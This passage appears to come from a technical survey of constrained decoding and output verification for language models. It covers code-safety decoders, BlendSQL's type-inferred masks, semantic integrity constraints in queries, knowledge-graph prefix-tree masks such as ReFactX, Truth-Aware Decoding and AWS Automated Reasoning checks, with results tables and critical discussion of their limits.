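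The theory has stronger support. Maghera and colleagues prove that AGDecode is sound and complete if it has an ideal solver that always returns an answer, and they checked the core theorems with Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. These proofs cover the general method, but they do not establish that the Python prototype implements it correctly, that the handwritten rules describe C accurately, or that Z3 will return an answer in time. The rules also lack a full model of memory, so even a perfect implementation could not guarantee memory safety in general.

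### Does ChopChop need replacing?

Maghera and colleagues argue that ChopChop is unsuitable for rules that depend on values. A program space has to be a finite structure, and it would need a separate symbol for every combination of variable values. A single 32-bit integer has more than four billion possible values. They also object that a pruning function must both define the rule and carry out the search. This prevents a solver from reasoning about all the constraints together, and it forces the user to build any approximation into the rule itself.

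The AGDecode paper did not test ChopChop on its C tasks, citing the number of symbols. No experiment therefore shows that AGDecode performs better than ChopChop on any task, so the comparison rests only on the argument.

It is convincing for rules that require exact values, but the `malloc` example doesn't require them. A checker could label each pointer as NULL, non-NULL or unknown, and each number as zero, nonzero or unknown. Nagy and colleagues explain that pruning functions can encode any finite set of labels, such as odd and even. ChopChop could therefore probably enforce simple versions of the same C rules, although neither group has tried it.

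Such labels would fail when safety depends on arithmetic. After a check that `num` is greater than 5, dividing by `num - 3` is safe, but the label "not zero" for `num` does not prove this. A solver can use the exact condition if it finishes in time. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that infinite sets of labels, such as ranges of numbers, are harder to handle.

The ChopChop paper also accepts part of the objection to pruning functions. The system does not stop a user from writing one that never finishes, and the paper suggests that a better interface may exist, with constrained Horn clauses as a possible basis for future versions. AGDecode is a plausible step in that direction, but so far only ChopChop has evidence of a higher success rate.

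### Satisfying the rule and doing the task

Even a perfect version of either tool would guarantee only the declared property. A C function that returns without doing anything breaks none of AGDecode's three rules. ChopChop's equivalence rule comes closer to the user's request because the original program defines what the new one must compute. But a model could satisfy the rule by returning the original program unchanged.

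Chen, Hernández López and Babikian (2026), in *Projectional Decoding*, measured the two kinds of success separately. Their models turned questions about pictures into small programs that compute the answer from a description of the scene. The declared rules required each operation to have inputs of the right number and type, and the steps to contain no cycles. A checker enforced these rules on a graph of the unfinished program. The table compares it with a grammar alone, in percent of programs:

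| Model | Met the rules, grammar only | Met the rules, with checker | Right answer, grammar only | Right answer, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 48.7 | 73.7 | 28.0 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 61.0 | 79.7 | 37.3 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 58.3 | 73.3 | 36.7 | 37.3 |

For the largest model, the checker increased the share of programs that met the rules by 15 percentage points but the share of correct answers by less than one. Many programs followed every rule but computed the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues suggest that the remaining violations occurred because the decoder entered dead ends and, like AGDecode's prototype, could not backtrack.

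A user can also try to declare the whole task as a formal rule, but the rule may be wrong. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sorting a list. If the rule requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The rule should also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

Their test collection includes 182 Dafny examples whose formal rule does not match the written request. Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker, verified the program in every case because it checks the program only against the formal rule.

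To find such mismatches, Amster and colleagues have one model translate the formal rule into plain English without access to the request. A second model compares the translation with the request. On the Dafny examples, this method detected 94.5% of the mismatches and accepted 91.7% of the correct rules. Its accuracy averaged over the two kinds of example was 93.1%, compared with 84.0% for a single model given both the request and the formal rule.

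## Declaring types and grounding rules in database queries

A developer who uses ChopChop or AGDecode has to write the rule. When a database query uses a model's answer, software can often infer the rule from the query. For example, if the query compares the answer with an amount, the answer has to be a number. *Play by the Type Rules* (Glenn, Samuel and Liu, 2025) describes software built at the bank Capital One that infers type constraints this way. Developers have to declare factuality constraints, and *Semantic Integrity Constraints* (Lee, Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do so in the query.

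### A query that calls a model

SQL is the standard language for querying databases. Suppose the shop keeps its past refunds in a table called `refunds`:

| order_id | amount_cents | reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1041 | 450 | faulty |
| 1042 | 2900 | delivered late |
| 1043 | 25000 | faulty |
| 1044 | 1200 | wrong item |

A customer now writes that a kettle came on time but has a cracked lid, and the staff want to see what the shop paid in similar cases. Their query leaves the reading to a model and the lookup to the database:

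```sql
SELECT order_id, amount_cents
FROM refunds
WHERE reason = {{LLMQA('Why does this customer want a refund?
  The kettle came on time, but the lid is cracked.')}}
```

The double braces are syntax from BlendSQL, the open-source extension of SQL that Glenn and colleagues used. `LLMQA` calls the model once, and BlendSQL replaces the braced expression with the result. If the model returns `faulty`, the condition becomes `reason = 'faulty'`, and the database returns orders 1041 and 1043. Another function, `LLMMap`, calls the model for each row. Because these calls are slow, BlendSQL applies the ordinary conditions first, so the model processes only the remaining rows.

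Small differences in wording can break such a query. If the model answers "broken lid", no row matches, and the database returns an empty list without reporting an error. Numeric comparisons can fail in a worse way, by returning a wrong answer. One of Glenn and colleagues' examples asks whether LeBron James is older than Steph Curry, whose age is in the table. SQLite, the database in the example, ranks any text above any number, so if a model answered "The answer is 40.", the comparison would be true whatever age the sentence contained.

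Some earlier systems called a model a second time to match an answer such as "Washington D.C." to the stored value "Washington DC". The extra call slows the query and can produce a wrong match.

### Inferring the constraint from the query

BlendSQL instead infers what the answer must look like from the place where the call stands. These are some of its rules, with `f()` for the call:

| Place in the query | Permitted answers |
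|---|---|
| `f() = TRUE` | True or false |
| `f() > 40` | A whole number |
| `f() BETWEEN 60.1 AND 80.3` | A decimal number |
| `SUM(f())` | Any number |
| `reason = f()` | One of the values in the `reason` column |
| `reason IN f()` | A list of values from the `reason` column |

The last two rules apply only to `LLMQA`. For the kettle query, the software proceeds as follows:

1. It collects the distinct values in the `reason` column, which are "faulty", "delivered late" and "wrong item".
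2. It adds them to the prompt as a hint.
3. It turns them into a regular expression and masks every token that would lead to anything else.
4. It inserts the answer into the query as a value of the right type.

A schema can also list permitted values, but a developer must keep the list up to date, whereas BlendSQL reads the values from the database when the query runs. If the rest of the query is correct, SQL's type checker will always accept the result. This guarantee depends on control of the generation loop, and according to its documentation, BlendSQL offers the constraint only for models that the user runs locally.

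The inferred type can also be too crude. In an example from the documentation, a query looks for the oldest gold medallist by sorting athletes by year of birth. The constraint ensures that each answer is a number, but the year doesn't show which of two athletes born in the same year is older. The developer can override the inference and require a date. Even then, the mask checks only for four digits, two digits and two digits, so it would accept an invalid date with 99 as both month and day.

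### Accuracy and speed

Glenn and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 questions from HybridQA, a collection that requires combining a table with Wikipedia text. One question asks for the points of the player who won the 2012 NRL Grand Final with Melbourne. An article identifies the player, but only the table contains the points. Llama 3.3 70B wrote a query for each question, and a smaller Llama model answered the calls inside it. The table compares this with giving the smaller model the question and the material directly, in percent correct:

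| Model | Table and all text | Table and retrieved sentences | Query written by the 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.8 | 9.7 | 12.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.8 | 37.7 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4 | 45.6 | 50.1 |

The 70B model on its own did better than all of these. It scored 57.8% using the table and retrieved sentences. In the last column, the small model did not have to split the question into steps itself.

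To measure the effect of the constraint, the study ran the queries with no type information, with a hint in the prompt, and with both the hint and the mask. Adding the mask gave the best results in every combination of models. Its largest gain was 6.6 percentage points, when the 3B model answered the calls in the 70B model's queries. That is about as much as the 3B model gained in the table above, so splitting the question into steps may have helped it little without the mask. A grammar for the queries was less useful. It prevented many syntax errors and helped the smaller models, but worsened the 70B model's results.

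The abstract of *Play by the type rules* also reports a 53% improvement in latency, but from a different experiment. On 60 questions about large tables, using the same 8B model and graphics card, BlendSQL averaged 0.76 seconds and LOTUS, a rival system, averaged 1.7 seconds. The systems also differ in how they plan queries, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the constraint. The abstract of a later version keeps the accuracy gain but omits the latency figure.

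Glenn and Samuel (2026) provide a better test in *Large Databases Need Small, Open-Weight Language Models* because they added BlendSQL's features one at a time. With Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from Google, the mask made queries 0.2 seconds faster on average. On a task that sorts car complaints into 24 categories, it raised the quality score by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. The prompt already listed the categories, but without the mask the model often wrote answers that weren't on the list. Across all the car queries, the average gain was only 0.04.

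### A permitted value can be the wrong one

In the kettle query, the mask allows "delivered late" as well as "faulty". If the model chooses "delivered late", the query passes the type check because that value exists in the column. The database then returns order 1042, and the staff see a plausible refund for the wrong kind of complaint. Without the mask, a wrong value would probably have matched nothing, and the empty list might have made someone suspicious.

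The mask also forces the model to choose a stored value when none is right. Suppose another customer wants a refund for ordering the same kettle twice by mistake. The query should return an empty list, but the model has to pick one of the three reasons, so the query returns unrelated refunds. The developer can avoid this by replacing the inferred list with one that includes "none of these", provided that the model picks that option.

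In an extreme case from Glenn and Samuel's results, a query used Gemma 4 E4B to identify damaged cars from sound recordings. The model answered FALSE for every recording. Every answer satisfied the type constraint, but the query returned nothing and scored 0. Other systems, using Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged a perfect score on the same query.

Wrong answers were also common in the HybridQA experiment. About 900 of the 70B model's 1,000 queries ran without an error, and 50.3% of those queries gave the right result when the 3B model answered the calls. The 3B model did not cause every failure, since the 70B model could write a valid query for the wrong question and the search could retrieve the wrong sentences.

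A checker can detect a wrong value only by comparing it with something other than the list of permitted values, such as the customer's message.

### Semantic integrity constraints

Databases have long enforced integrity constraints, which are rules about the data they store. The shop could declare that every refund has a positive amount and belongs to an existing order, and the database would reject any change that breaks either rule. Lee, Chan and colleagues propose semantic integrity constraints, which apply instead to the output of a model call inside a query.

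Suppose the refund table also has a `message` column with each customer's complaint. In the proposed notation, the shop could write:

```sql
FROM refunds
|> EXTEND EXTRACTIVE p'copy the fault described in {message}'
     AS fault STRING
|> EXTEND ABSTRACTIVE p'summarize {message}' AS summary STRING
|> ASSERT fault GROUNDED
|> ASSERT summary GROUNDED AND LENGTH(summary) < 200
     RETRY 1 IGNORE ON FAIL
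```

Each `|>` passes the table to the next step, and the text after `p` is a prompt. The model fills two new columns, and the `ASSERT` lines declare the constraints on them. If a summary fails, the software tries once more and leaves the row out if the second attempt also fails. The user could instead choose `CONTINUE`, which keeps the row and flags it, or `ABORT`, which cancels the query. If a later step adds up the refunds, leaving out rows would make the total too low.

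The paper defines six classes of constraint:

| Class | Example for the shop | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | The summary has fewer than 200 characters | Ordinary program |
| Inclusion and exclusion | The summary contains no email address, or does not discuss the customer's health | Program for exact words and patterns, model for topics |
| Grounding | The summary agrees with the message | Program for copied text, model for summaries |
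| Soundness | The reasons for classing a refund as suspicious are valid | Judge model |
| Relevance | The text describes the fault, as the prompt asked | Judge model |
| Assertion | Every link in the summary leads to a working page | Whatever the user supplies |

"Soundness" here describes the model's reasoning, whereas a sound checker is one that never accepts a violation.

A grounding constraint also covers intermediate steps. The paper's main example is a hospital query that extracts a patient's medical history from a record and then summarises it. Declaring the summary grounded makes the software check the summary against the extracted history and the history against the record. A program only has to confirm that the extracted words appear in the record, but a fact-checking model or a judge model has to decide whether the summary agrees with the extracted history.

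A value can match the source exactly and still be wrong. A model asked to extract the medical history might copy the patient's social history word for word, and the grounding check would accept it. Like BlendSQL's types, the exact checks can only establish that a value is permitted. Lee, Chan and colleagues intend the relevance constraint to catch such errors, but it relies on a judge model, which can also be wrong.

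### Steering generation or trying again

Before the query runs, the proposed system would place each check directly after the model call it concerns and add the constraint to that call's prompt. It could then enforce some constraints during generation. A token mask can enforce many domain constraints. It can also enforce grounding for copied text by allowing only tokens that continue a passage of the source. Lee, Chan and colleagues knew of no library that offered a mask for copied text, but BlendSQL's documentation lists one, a return type called `substring`. For a summary, a fact-checking model could test each sentence as soon as it is generated, and the software could backtrack if the sentence has no support.

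The system can enforce any of the constraints after generation. If an answer fails, the system can call the model again with an explanation of the failure, add examples of earlier answers that passed, or switch to a stronger model. Lee, Chan and colleagues recommend masks only for simple constraints, because complicated ones may push the model into text it would otherwise rarely write.

The system should also choose the checks that use the fewest resources while being reliable enough for the user. To do this, it needs an estimate of how often each model-based check makes a mistake. That estimate requires people to label examples, and it may no longer hold when the data change. The paper suggests several approaches but leaves the problem open. Constraints can also conflict. For example, a hospital may want every detail of a diagnosis but no personal information, even though the details include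 dates and doctors' names. The proposed system would warn about such conflicts and let the user decide which constraint to relax.

### What exists so far

BlendSQL is working software with measured results, but the semantic integrity constraints paper describes a design and reports no experiments. Its first version, from March 2025, says the group was building grounding constraints into VectraFlow, a data system at Brown University. The published version gives no results from that work.

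The same lead author has since helped build and test *Evergreen* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026), a system for one kind of grounding check. It verifies claims in model-written summaries of a whole table, such as "the majority of reviews are positive". A model translates each claim into a query. For this claim, another model call labels each review as positive or not, and ordinary code calculates the share of positive reviews and compares it with one half. The code stops early if the remaining reviews cannot change the result.

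The test used 16 claims about three sets of restaurant reviews, each with at least 1,600 reviews:

| Method | Model that reads the reviews | Correct verdicts | Cost per claim | Time per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model alone | Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% | $1.00 | 91 s |
| Evergreen | Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | $3.71 | 166 s |
| Evergreen | Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | $0.02 | 40 s |

The judge model was at a disadvantage because the reviews did not all fit into its prompt and the software cut off the rest. The perfect score also needs some caution, because it measures agreement with an unoptimised version of Evergreen in which three models, including Opus 4.6, voted on every review. Nobody read all the reviews to establish the right verdicts.

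The weaker models had the most trouble with the claim that some reviewers enjoyed the restaurant's bacon fries. According to the reference, no reviewer had, but one praised the bacon and the fries separately. The models wrongly labelled that review as a match, and Evergreen accepted the claim because it needed only one supporting review.

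## Restricting statements to facts in a knowledge base

BlendSQL restricts a model's answer to the values in a database column. A similar mask can restrict a whole statement to the facts in a knowledge base. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Danny Boyle", "date of birth" and "20 October 1956". Such a knowledge base is also called a knowledge graph, because facts that share a subject or an object form a network.

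The shop could use this to enforce part of the rulebook rule during generation. A mask for that rule seemed useless earlier because nearly every unfinished sentence has some true ending. A fixed list of approved statements solves this problem, since the software only has to check whether the text so far is the start of one of them.

### A tree of four facts

Suppose the shop stores four facts:

- kettle, refund period, 30 days
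- kettle, refund method, bank transfer
- kettle, warranty, 2 years
- toaster, refund period, 14 days

A prefix tree, also known as a trie, arranges them so that facts with the same beginning share a branch:

```
start
├─ kettle
│  ├─ refund
│  │  ├─ period ─ 30 ─ days
│  │  └─ method ─ bank ─ transfer
│  └─ warranty ─ 2 ─ years
└─ toaster ─ refund ─ period ─ 14 ─ days
```

If every word is one token, the mask can read the permitted tokens directly from the tree:

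| Text so far | Tokens that remain | Facts still possible |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `kettle` `toaster` | 4 |
| `kettle` | `refund` `warranty` | 3 |
| `kettle refund` | `period` `method` | 2 |
| `kettle refund period` | `30` | 1 |
| `kettle refund period 30` | `days` | 1 |

In the fourth row, the model may assign `90` a much higher probability than `30`, but once it has selected the product and the topic, the tree allows only `30`.

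Every branch ends in a stored fact, so any text the mask allows can still be completed. For this list the checker is both sound and complete, unlike Mündler and colleagues' parser for TypeScript. But it accepts only the stored wording. The mask would block "You have 30 days to return a kettle" at the first word, even though the sentence agrees with the rulebook. An assistant that also has to talk to customers therefore needs a way to switch the mask on and off.

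### ReFactX: looking up a fact by writing it

*ReFactX* (Pozzi, Palmonari and colleagues, 2025) gives the model that switch. The prompt tells the model to plan its answer, to write `Fact:` whenever it needs a fact, and to base the answer on the facts it has collected. The facts come from Wikidata, a public knowledge base that volunteers maintain. For the question "When was Danny Boyle born?", the process runs as follows:

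1. The model writes `Fact:`. The software recognises the command and turns the mask on.
2. The model writes `<Danny Boyle> <`. Its most probable next token is `born`, but no stored fact begins that way. In the paper's example only `date` and `given` remain, and the model chooses `date`.
3. The model completes `<date of birth>` and starts the date. Without the mask it would have written a wrong one. The tree contains a single date of birth for Boyle, so the result is `<1956-10-20>`.
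4. The fact is complete, so the software turns the mask off and the model continues in free text.

A harder question, about when the director of *Slumdog Millionaire* was born, takes two such lookups. The first finds the director, and the second finds the director's birth date.

An early choice can lead the model into the wrong branch, as the mask did with the refund reason "delivered late". ReFactX reduces this risk with beam search, which keeps several partial texts and extends the most probable ones. Pozzi and colleagues kept three. In early tests, models kept repeating the same fact, so the software also counts the unused facts below each point in the tree and closes a branch once the model has written all of them.

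### 800 million facts

The tree holds more than 800 million facts from the Wikidata release of 11 December 2024. Wikidata identifies people and things by codes that a language model can't interpret, so the software replaces the codes with names and adds a description when a name may be ambiguous, as in "Jane Hajduk (American actress)".

A tree of this size does not fit into ordinary memory, so ReFactX keeps it in a PostgreSQL database on disk. For the first few tokens of a fact, each row lists the permitted next tokens. Deeper in the tree, a row holds a whole subtree, which the software loads into memory at once. If rows switch to holding subtrees at seven tokens, 99% of these subtrees take up less than 116 kilobytes. The complete index takes up 95 gigabytes, and models with different tokenizers need separate indexes.

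Generating 4,000 tokens took 303.89 seconds with the mask and 300.14 without it, an increase of 1.3%. The percentage is this low because the hardware was slow. A 3-billion-parameter model running on an Nvidia Tesla T4 needed 75 milliseconds per token, and the lookups added about one millisecond to each. On a machine that generates a token in 6 milliseconds, like the H100 in XGrammar's tests, the same lookup would add about 15%. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026), which uses prefix trees to restrict a model to valid items in a catalogue, warns that simple implementations cause severe delays on GPUs and similar chips.

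### More reliable answers, but fewer of them

Pozzi and colleagues tested four models on 200 questions from each of three public collections and on 278 questions about company ownership and control from a European central bank. They compared ReFactX with the same model and prompt without the mask, so that the model wrote its "facts" from memory. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly. Precision leaves out the questions it did not answer. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B, in percent:

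| Questions | Precision, from memory | Precision, ReFactX | Accuracy, from memory | Accuracy, ReFactX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 61.4 | 93.6 | 56.5 | 81.0 |
| Mintaka | 83.7 | 91.8 | 82.0 | 56.0 |
| WebQSP | 82.1 | 85.2 | 80.5 | 63.5 |
| Central bank | 23.1 | 50.0 | 18.3 | 42.8 |

The other three models followed the same pattern, with precision rising on every collection but accuracy rising only on the first and last. On Mintaka, Llama answered about 61% of the questions with ReFactX and 98% from memory, so some of the gain in precision there may come from skipping hard questions. Skipping questions cannot explain the rise in accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Even Qwen2.5 7B with ReFactX got 73.0% right on that collection, compared with 45.0% for the 72B version from memory.

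Llama 3.3 70B also judged whether the answers were correct, including its own. Plain string comparison gave much lower scores, since it counts a correct date in a different format as an error.

Pozzi and colleagues offer two explanations for the lost accuracy. First, the models could already answer most of the questions in Mintaka and WebQSP, so there was little to gain. Second, some questions do not suit the method. To count the films that Danny Boyle has directed, for example, the model would have to list them all and detect when the list is complete. On the bank's counting questions, the two largest models scored below 10%. Each fact can also be used in only one direction, so a model can get from *Slumdog Millionaire* to its director but cannot use the same fact to get from "Danny Boyle" to the film. For the bank's small knowledge base, the researchers added each fact in reverse. For counting,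 they suggest that the model look up the relevant names with ReFactX and leave the calculation to a database query.

### Restricting answers to known names

A weaker constraint requires only that the answer be the name of something in the knowledge base. *NaviGATE* (2026), a system that predicts missing facts in a knowledge graph, enforces this constraint with a prefix tree of names to stop the model from inventing entities. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues, 2025) uses the same constraint to measure what models know.

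Tests often compare an answer with a reference word for word. When asked what the Washington Square Arch is made of, a model answered "marble" and scored zero because the reference was "Tuckahoe marble". El Hamdani and colleagues' software collects every name that the knowledge base lists for the relation in question, in this case the materials of all objects. It builds a prefix tree from these names and uses it to restrict the model's answer to one or more of them. Under this restriction, the model answered "Tuckahoe marble".

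The researchers wrote 19,137 questions from YAGO, a cleaned-up version of part of Wikidata. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of the model's names that are right with the share of the right names that it gave. To separate the effects of the wording and the short list, they also ran a version that allowed any of 3.6 million names:

| Model | No constraint | Any known name | Names listed for the relation |
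|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8 | 29.1 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.3 | 35.8 | 46.0 |

El Hamdani and colleagues conclude that ordinary scoring misses much of what models know. The middle column is good evidence for this, because a model is unlikely to pick the right name out of 3.6 million by luck. The last column is harder to interpret because a short list also removes wrong answers, as in a multiple-choice exam. For the larger model, the short list accounts for about three quarters of the gain. Guessing alone doesn't explain the scores, since always giving the most common answer for the relation scored only 5.1. But picking an answer from a list is easier than recalling it, so the two columns measure somewhat different kinds of knowledge.

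On questions whose lists were short enough to fit in the prompt, putting the list there worked almost as well as the mask for Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 32.5 with the prompt and 33.0 with the mask. SmolLM2 1.7B, a much smaller model, scored only 4.3 with the prompt and 14.6 with the mask.

A statement can be false even when every name in it is permitted. In the paper's illustration, the model has to list Lionel Messi's teams and includes the Spanish national team. Spain's team is on the list of permitted names because other people have played for it, but Messi played for Argentina. ReFactX would have blocked this answer inside a `Fact:` line, because its tree contains complete facts.

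### Following a path through the graph

Many questions need several facts in a row. ReFactX lets the model choose each one separately, so nothing requires the second to follow from the first. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, build the tree from whole paths instead, in which each fact starts where the previous one ended. Their system works in four steps:

1. Software identifies the people and things that the question mentions and collects every path of up to two facts that starts from them.
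2. It writes the paths as text and stores them in a prefix tree. This takes about 0.3 seconds per question.
3. A small model, trained for the task, generates ten paths under the mask. After each path the mask ends, and the model freely writes a possible answer.
4. A larger general model reads the ten paths and answers and writes the final answer, also without a mask.

When asked who Niall Ferguson's wife is, the small model with the mask went from Ferguson to a child, then to the child's other parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. Without the mask, it invented both steps and gave a wrong name. The constrained answer is correct, but the path does not prove it, since two people can have a child without being married.

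On two question sets, WebQSP and CWQ, every path behind a correct answer was in the graph when the constraint was applied. When Luo and colleagues removed the constraint on CWQ, only 48.1% of the paths behind correct answers were in the graph, but the share of questions answered correctly hardly changed. On WebQSP, removing it lowered both shares. In one WebQSP example, the unconstrained model wrote that the football player JaMarcus Russell was born in Tampa and then answered, correctly, that he comes from Mobile, Alabama. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era*, therefore treat following the graph and answering correctly as separate properties. Following the graph matters in itself to an operator who has to justify an answer.

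The reference answers in these collections are unreliable. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked samples by hand and found only 52% of the WebQSP answers and 49.3% of the CWQ answers correct. They built a new collection from current Wikidata facts, and 96.3% of it passed the same kind of check. On its test questions, GPT-4o scored 54.2% alone, 59.0% with graph-constrained reasoning, and 84.9% when given exactly the facts needed for each question. Most of the remaining difficulty is therefore in finding the relevant facts, and a mask that allows every path near the subject helps only a little with that.

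### Truth-Aware Decoding: a checker for every token

These systems all need a list of permitted texts. *Truth-Aware Decoding* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2025) proposes a more general method. Before each token, a checker consults a knowledge base and allows only tokens that keep the text consistent with it. The decoder then picks the most probable allowed token.

The proposal also uses the combined probability of the permitted tokens, which Alpay and Alakkad call the safe mass. It is the same Z that an ordinary mask uses to rescale probabilities. In the paper's example, four tokens have probabilities of 0.42, 0.28, 0.20 and 0.10, and the checker rejects the last, so the safe mass is 0.90. The decoder chooses the first token. If the safe mass falls below a threshold set by the operator, the software searches for more facts and updates the checker. If that doesn't help, it stops without answering.

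Abstention helps when no permitted answer is right, as in some BlendSQL queries. Suppose a customer asks about a blender, but none of the shop's four facts is about blenders. The model gives `blender` a probability of 95%, but the tree allows only `kettle` and `toaster`. With a threshold of 0.5, the software would abstain instead of stating a fact about the wrong product.

But a low safe mass can also mean that the knowledge base is right and the model is wrong. If the model gives `90` a probability of 0.8 after `kettle refund period`, and gives the correct answer, `30`, only 0.15, the same threshold makes the software withhold the correct answer. A difference in wording has the same effect, as when the model gave `born` a higher probability than `date of birth`. The safe mass measures how far the model and the checker disagree, but not which of them is wrong.

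Alpay and Alakkad prove that if the checker is sound, every text the decoder produces agrees with the knowledge base. The proof is short because it assumes the difficult part, that each accepted token keeps the text consistent. They also prove that if an incomplete checker rejects a token that a true statement needs, the decoder can never produce that statement, just as the TypeScript parser blocked the name `isPalindrome`. They warn that a checker can also miss a contradiction and accept text that conflicts with the knowledge base.

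The proposal leaves open how to build such a checker. The factual verifier outlined in the paper compares a claim with stored facts, but the decoder has to accept or reject one token at a time, and most unfinished sentences do not yet make a claim. The accompanying code, written for the mathematical proof checker Lean, demonstrates the method on a vocabulary of three tokens named "fact", "support" and "filler". The checker in this demonstration rejects only "filler", and the output is "fact, fact, fact".

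Checking every token in the vocabulary at each step would also be slow. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an assumed 40 microseconds per check, Alpay and Alakkad estimate 256 seconds for a text of 128 tokens. They reduce this to 7.7 seconds by assuming that the software can skip 88% of the tokens and process the rest in batches. According to the abstract, case studies confirm a reduction in false statements, but the paper's accuracy figures of 72% and 89% come from what it calls a "numerical example", and no experiment with a language model supports them.

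### False and outdated facts

A perfect mask guarantees that a statement is in the knowledge base, but not that it is true. El Hamdani and colleagues found errors in Wikidata, such as a politician whose party is "independent politician" and a scientist whose award is in fact a fellowship. They therefore used YAGO, which has type constraints on what each relation may connect and leaves out about 28% of Wikidata's facts. Type constraints can remove a fellowship from a list of awards, but they can't catch a wrong date of birth, because it is still a date.

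Outdated facts are harder to detect. WebQSP includes a question about who is president of Peru "now" and lists the answer as Ollanta Humala, whose term ended in 2016. The dataset relies on Freebase, a knowledge base last released in 2016. A prefix tree built from Freebase could force a model to name Humala even if it would otherwise name the current president.

Wikidata can attach qualifiers to a fact, such as when it held, but ReFactX leaves them out. Similarly, if the shop's rulebook allows refunds for 30 days, and longer for faulty goods, the fact "kettle, refund period, 30 days" omits the exception for faulty goods, but the mask would still enforce it.

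To guard against outdated facts, El Hamdani and colleagues kept only YAGO facts that were also in Wikidata. This removes facts that Wikidata has since corrected, but not errors that remain in both. An operator can also update the tree. *To Know is to Construct* (2026) describes a memory for AI agents that adds new concepts to its prefix tree as they arrive. But the model generates these entries without constraints, so a mistake could become permitted text for later answers.

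### Missing and irrelevant facts

A knowledge base can also lack the answer. In one example from Luo and colleagues, the question was who plays Ken Barlow in the British series *Coronation Street*. The graph did not contain the actor, William Roache, and the system wrongly gave the character's name as the answer.

Missing facts are especially risky when a system treats their absence as evidence. Liu and colleagues point out that an empty search result does not show that something is false unless the knowledge base is known to be complete. But under ReFactX's prompt, a model that finds no proof of an event "can assume that event didn't happen". If the shop's phone call records were incomplete, an assistant with this instruction could tell a customer that a call never took place.

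*Constrained Entity Selection under Partial Knowledge for LLM-Based Knowledge Graph QA* (2026) avoids this inference by marking each constraint as satisfied, violated or unknown. It filters out possible answers that the graph explicitly contradicts. According to the paper, wrong facts and missing entities can still make the method reject a right answer or support a wrong one.

In other cases the fact is true but does not answer the question. When asked which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represented, Luo and colleagues' system followed a valid path from her government position to Queensland and answered "Queensland", but the correct answer was the district of South Brisbane. The mask could not prevent this error because it checks only whether the path exists in the graph.

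Luo and colleagues discuss both failures. Their claim of "zero hallucination" means only that every path is in the graph, and they acknowledge that gaps and errors in the graph can let false statements through. They suggest comparing several sources, such as web pages and documents, and improving the model's choice of paths, but the system they tested includes neither remedy.

### The text around the facts

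In both ReFactX and graph-constrained reasoning, the model writes its final answer without a mask, so a model using ReFactX could look up the correct fact about Danny Boyle's birth and still wrongly answer "1965". On the bank's questions, everything that Llama 3.3 70B wrote in a `Fact:` line was in the knowledge base, but half of the answers it gave were wrong because it chose the wrong facts or made a mistake after the lookup. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o had all the facts it needed in the prompt and still missed about 15% of the questions, more than errors in the collection are likely to explain.

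The shop could avoid this gap by having ordinary software show customers the stored fact verbatim. That would work for "How long do I have to return a kettle?" but not for a customer who describes a cracked lid and asks what to do. The answer to that customer has to combine several rules with the details of the case, so the shop would need to check the finished reply, for example by translating it into logic.

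## Checking answers against a rulebook translated into logic

Amazon Web Services sells a checker called Automated Reasoning checks. Language models translate a company's rulebook into logical rules, and later translate each answer into the same terms. A solver then determines whether the answer follows from the rules. The solver is exact, so the reliability of the result depends on the two translations.

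### From a rulebook to a verdict

An, Bayless and colleagues, who developed the service, describe the process in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. Suppose the shop's rulebook contains the sentence "Items bought within 30 days are refundable."

1. The software splits the rulebook into passages. For each passage, a model declares variables and writes rules about them. Here it might declare `daysSincePurchase`, a whole number, and `isRefundable`, which is true or false.
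2. The software merges variables that appear to mean the same thing and combines the rules into one policy.
3. Staff can review the policy in structured English and run test questions with known verdicts. They also get a report that links each rule to its source sentences and scores the policy's coverage and accuracy.
4. When the assistant answers a customer, three models separately translate the exchange into premises (the facts of the case) and claims (what the answer concludes). "You bought it 10 days ago, so you can have a refund" has the premise `daysSincePurchase = 10` and the claim `isRefundable = true`.
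5. A solver compares the three translations. By default, all three must have the same meaning.
6. The solver tests the claim against the policy and returns a verdict, usually with the rules that led to it.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* lists seven verdicts. The examples in this table assume a policy under which an item is refundable if and only if the customer bought it within the last 30 days:

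| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The rules and premises prove the claim | "You bought it 10 days ago, so you can have a refund" |
| Invalid | The rules and premises prove the opposite | "You bought it 45 days ago, so you can have a refund" |
| Satisfiable | The claim is compatible with the rules and premises but does not follow from them | "You can have a refund", with no purchase date |
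| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules or each other | The customer gives two different purchase dates for one kettle |
| Translation ambiguous | Too few of the translations agree | "You've had it about a month, so you can have a refund" |
| No translations | The policy has no variables for the text | "The kettle also comes in red" |
| Too complex | The text exceeds the processing limits | An answer with hundreds of connected claims |

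If an answer contains several claims, the worst verdict determines the overall result. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service returns findings but never blocks an answer, so the shop's own software has to act on the findings. The service also needs the complete answer, so the assistant cannot show the customer text while generating it. A check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

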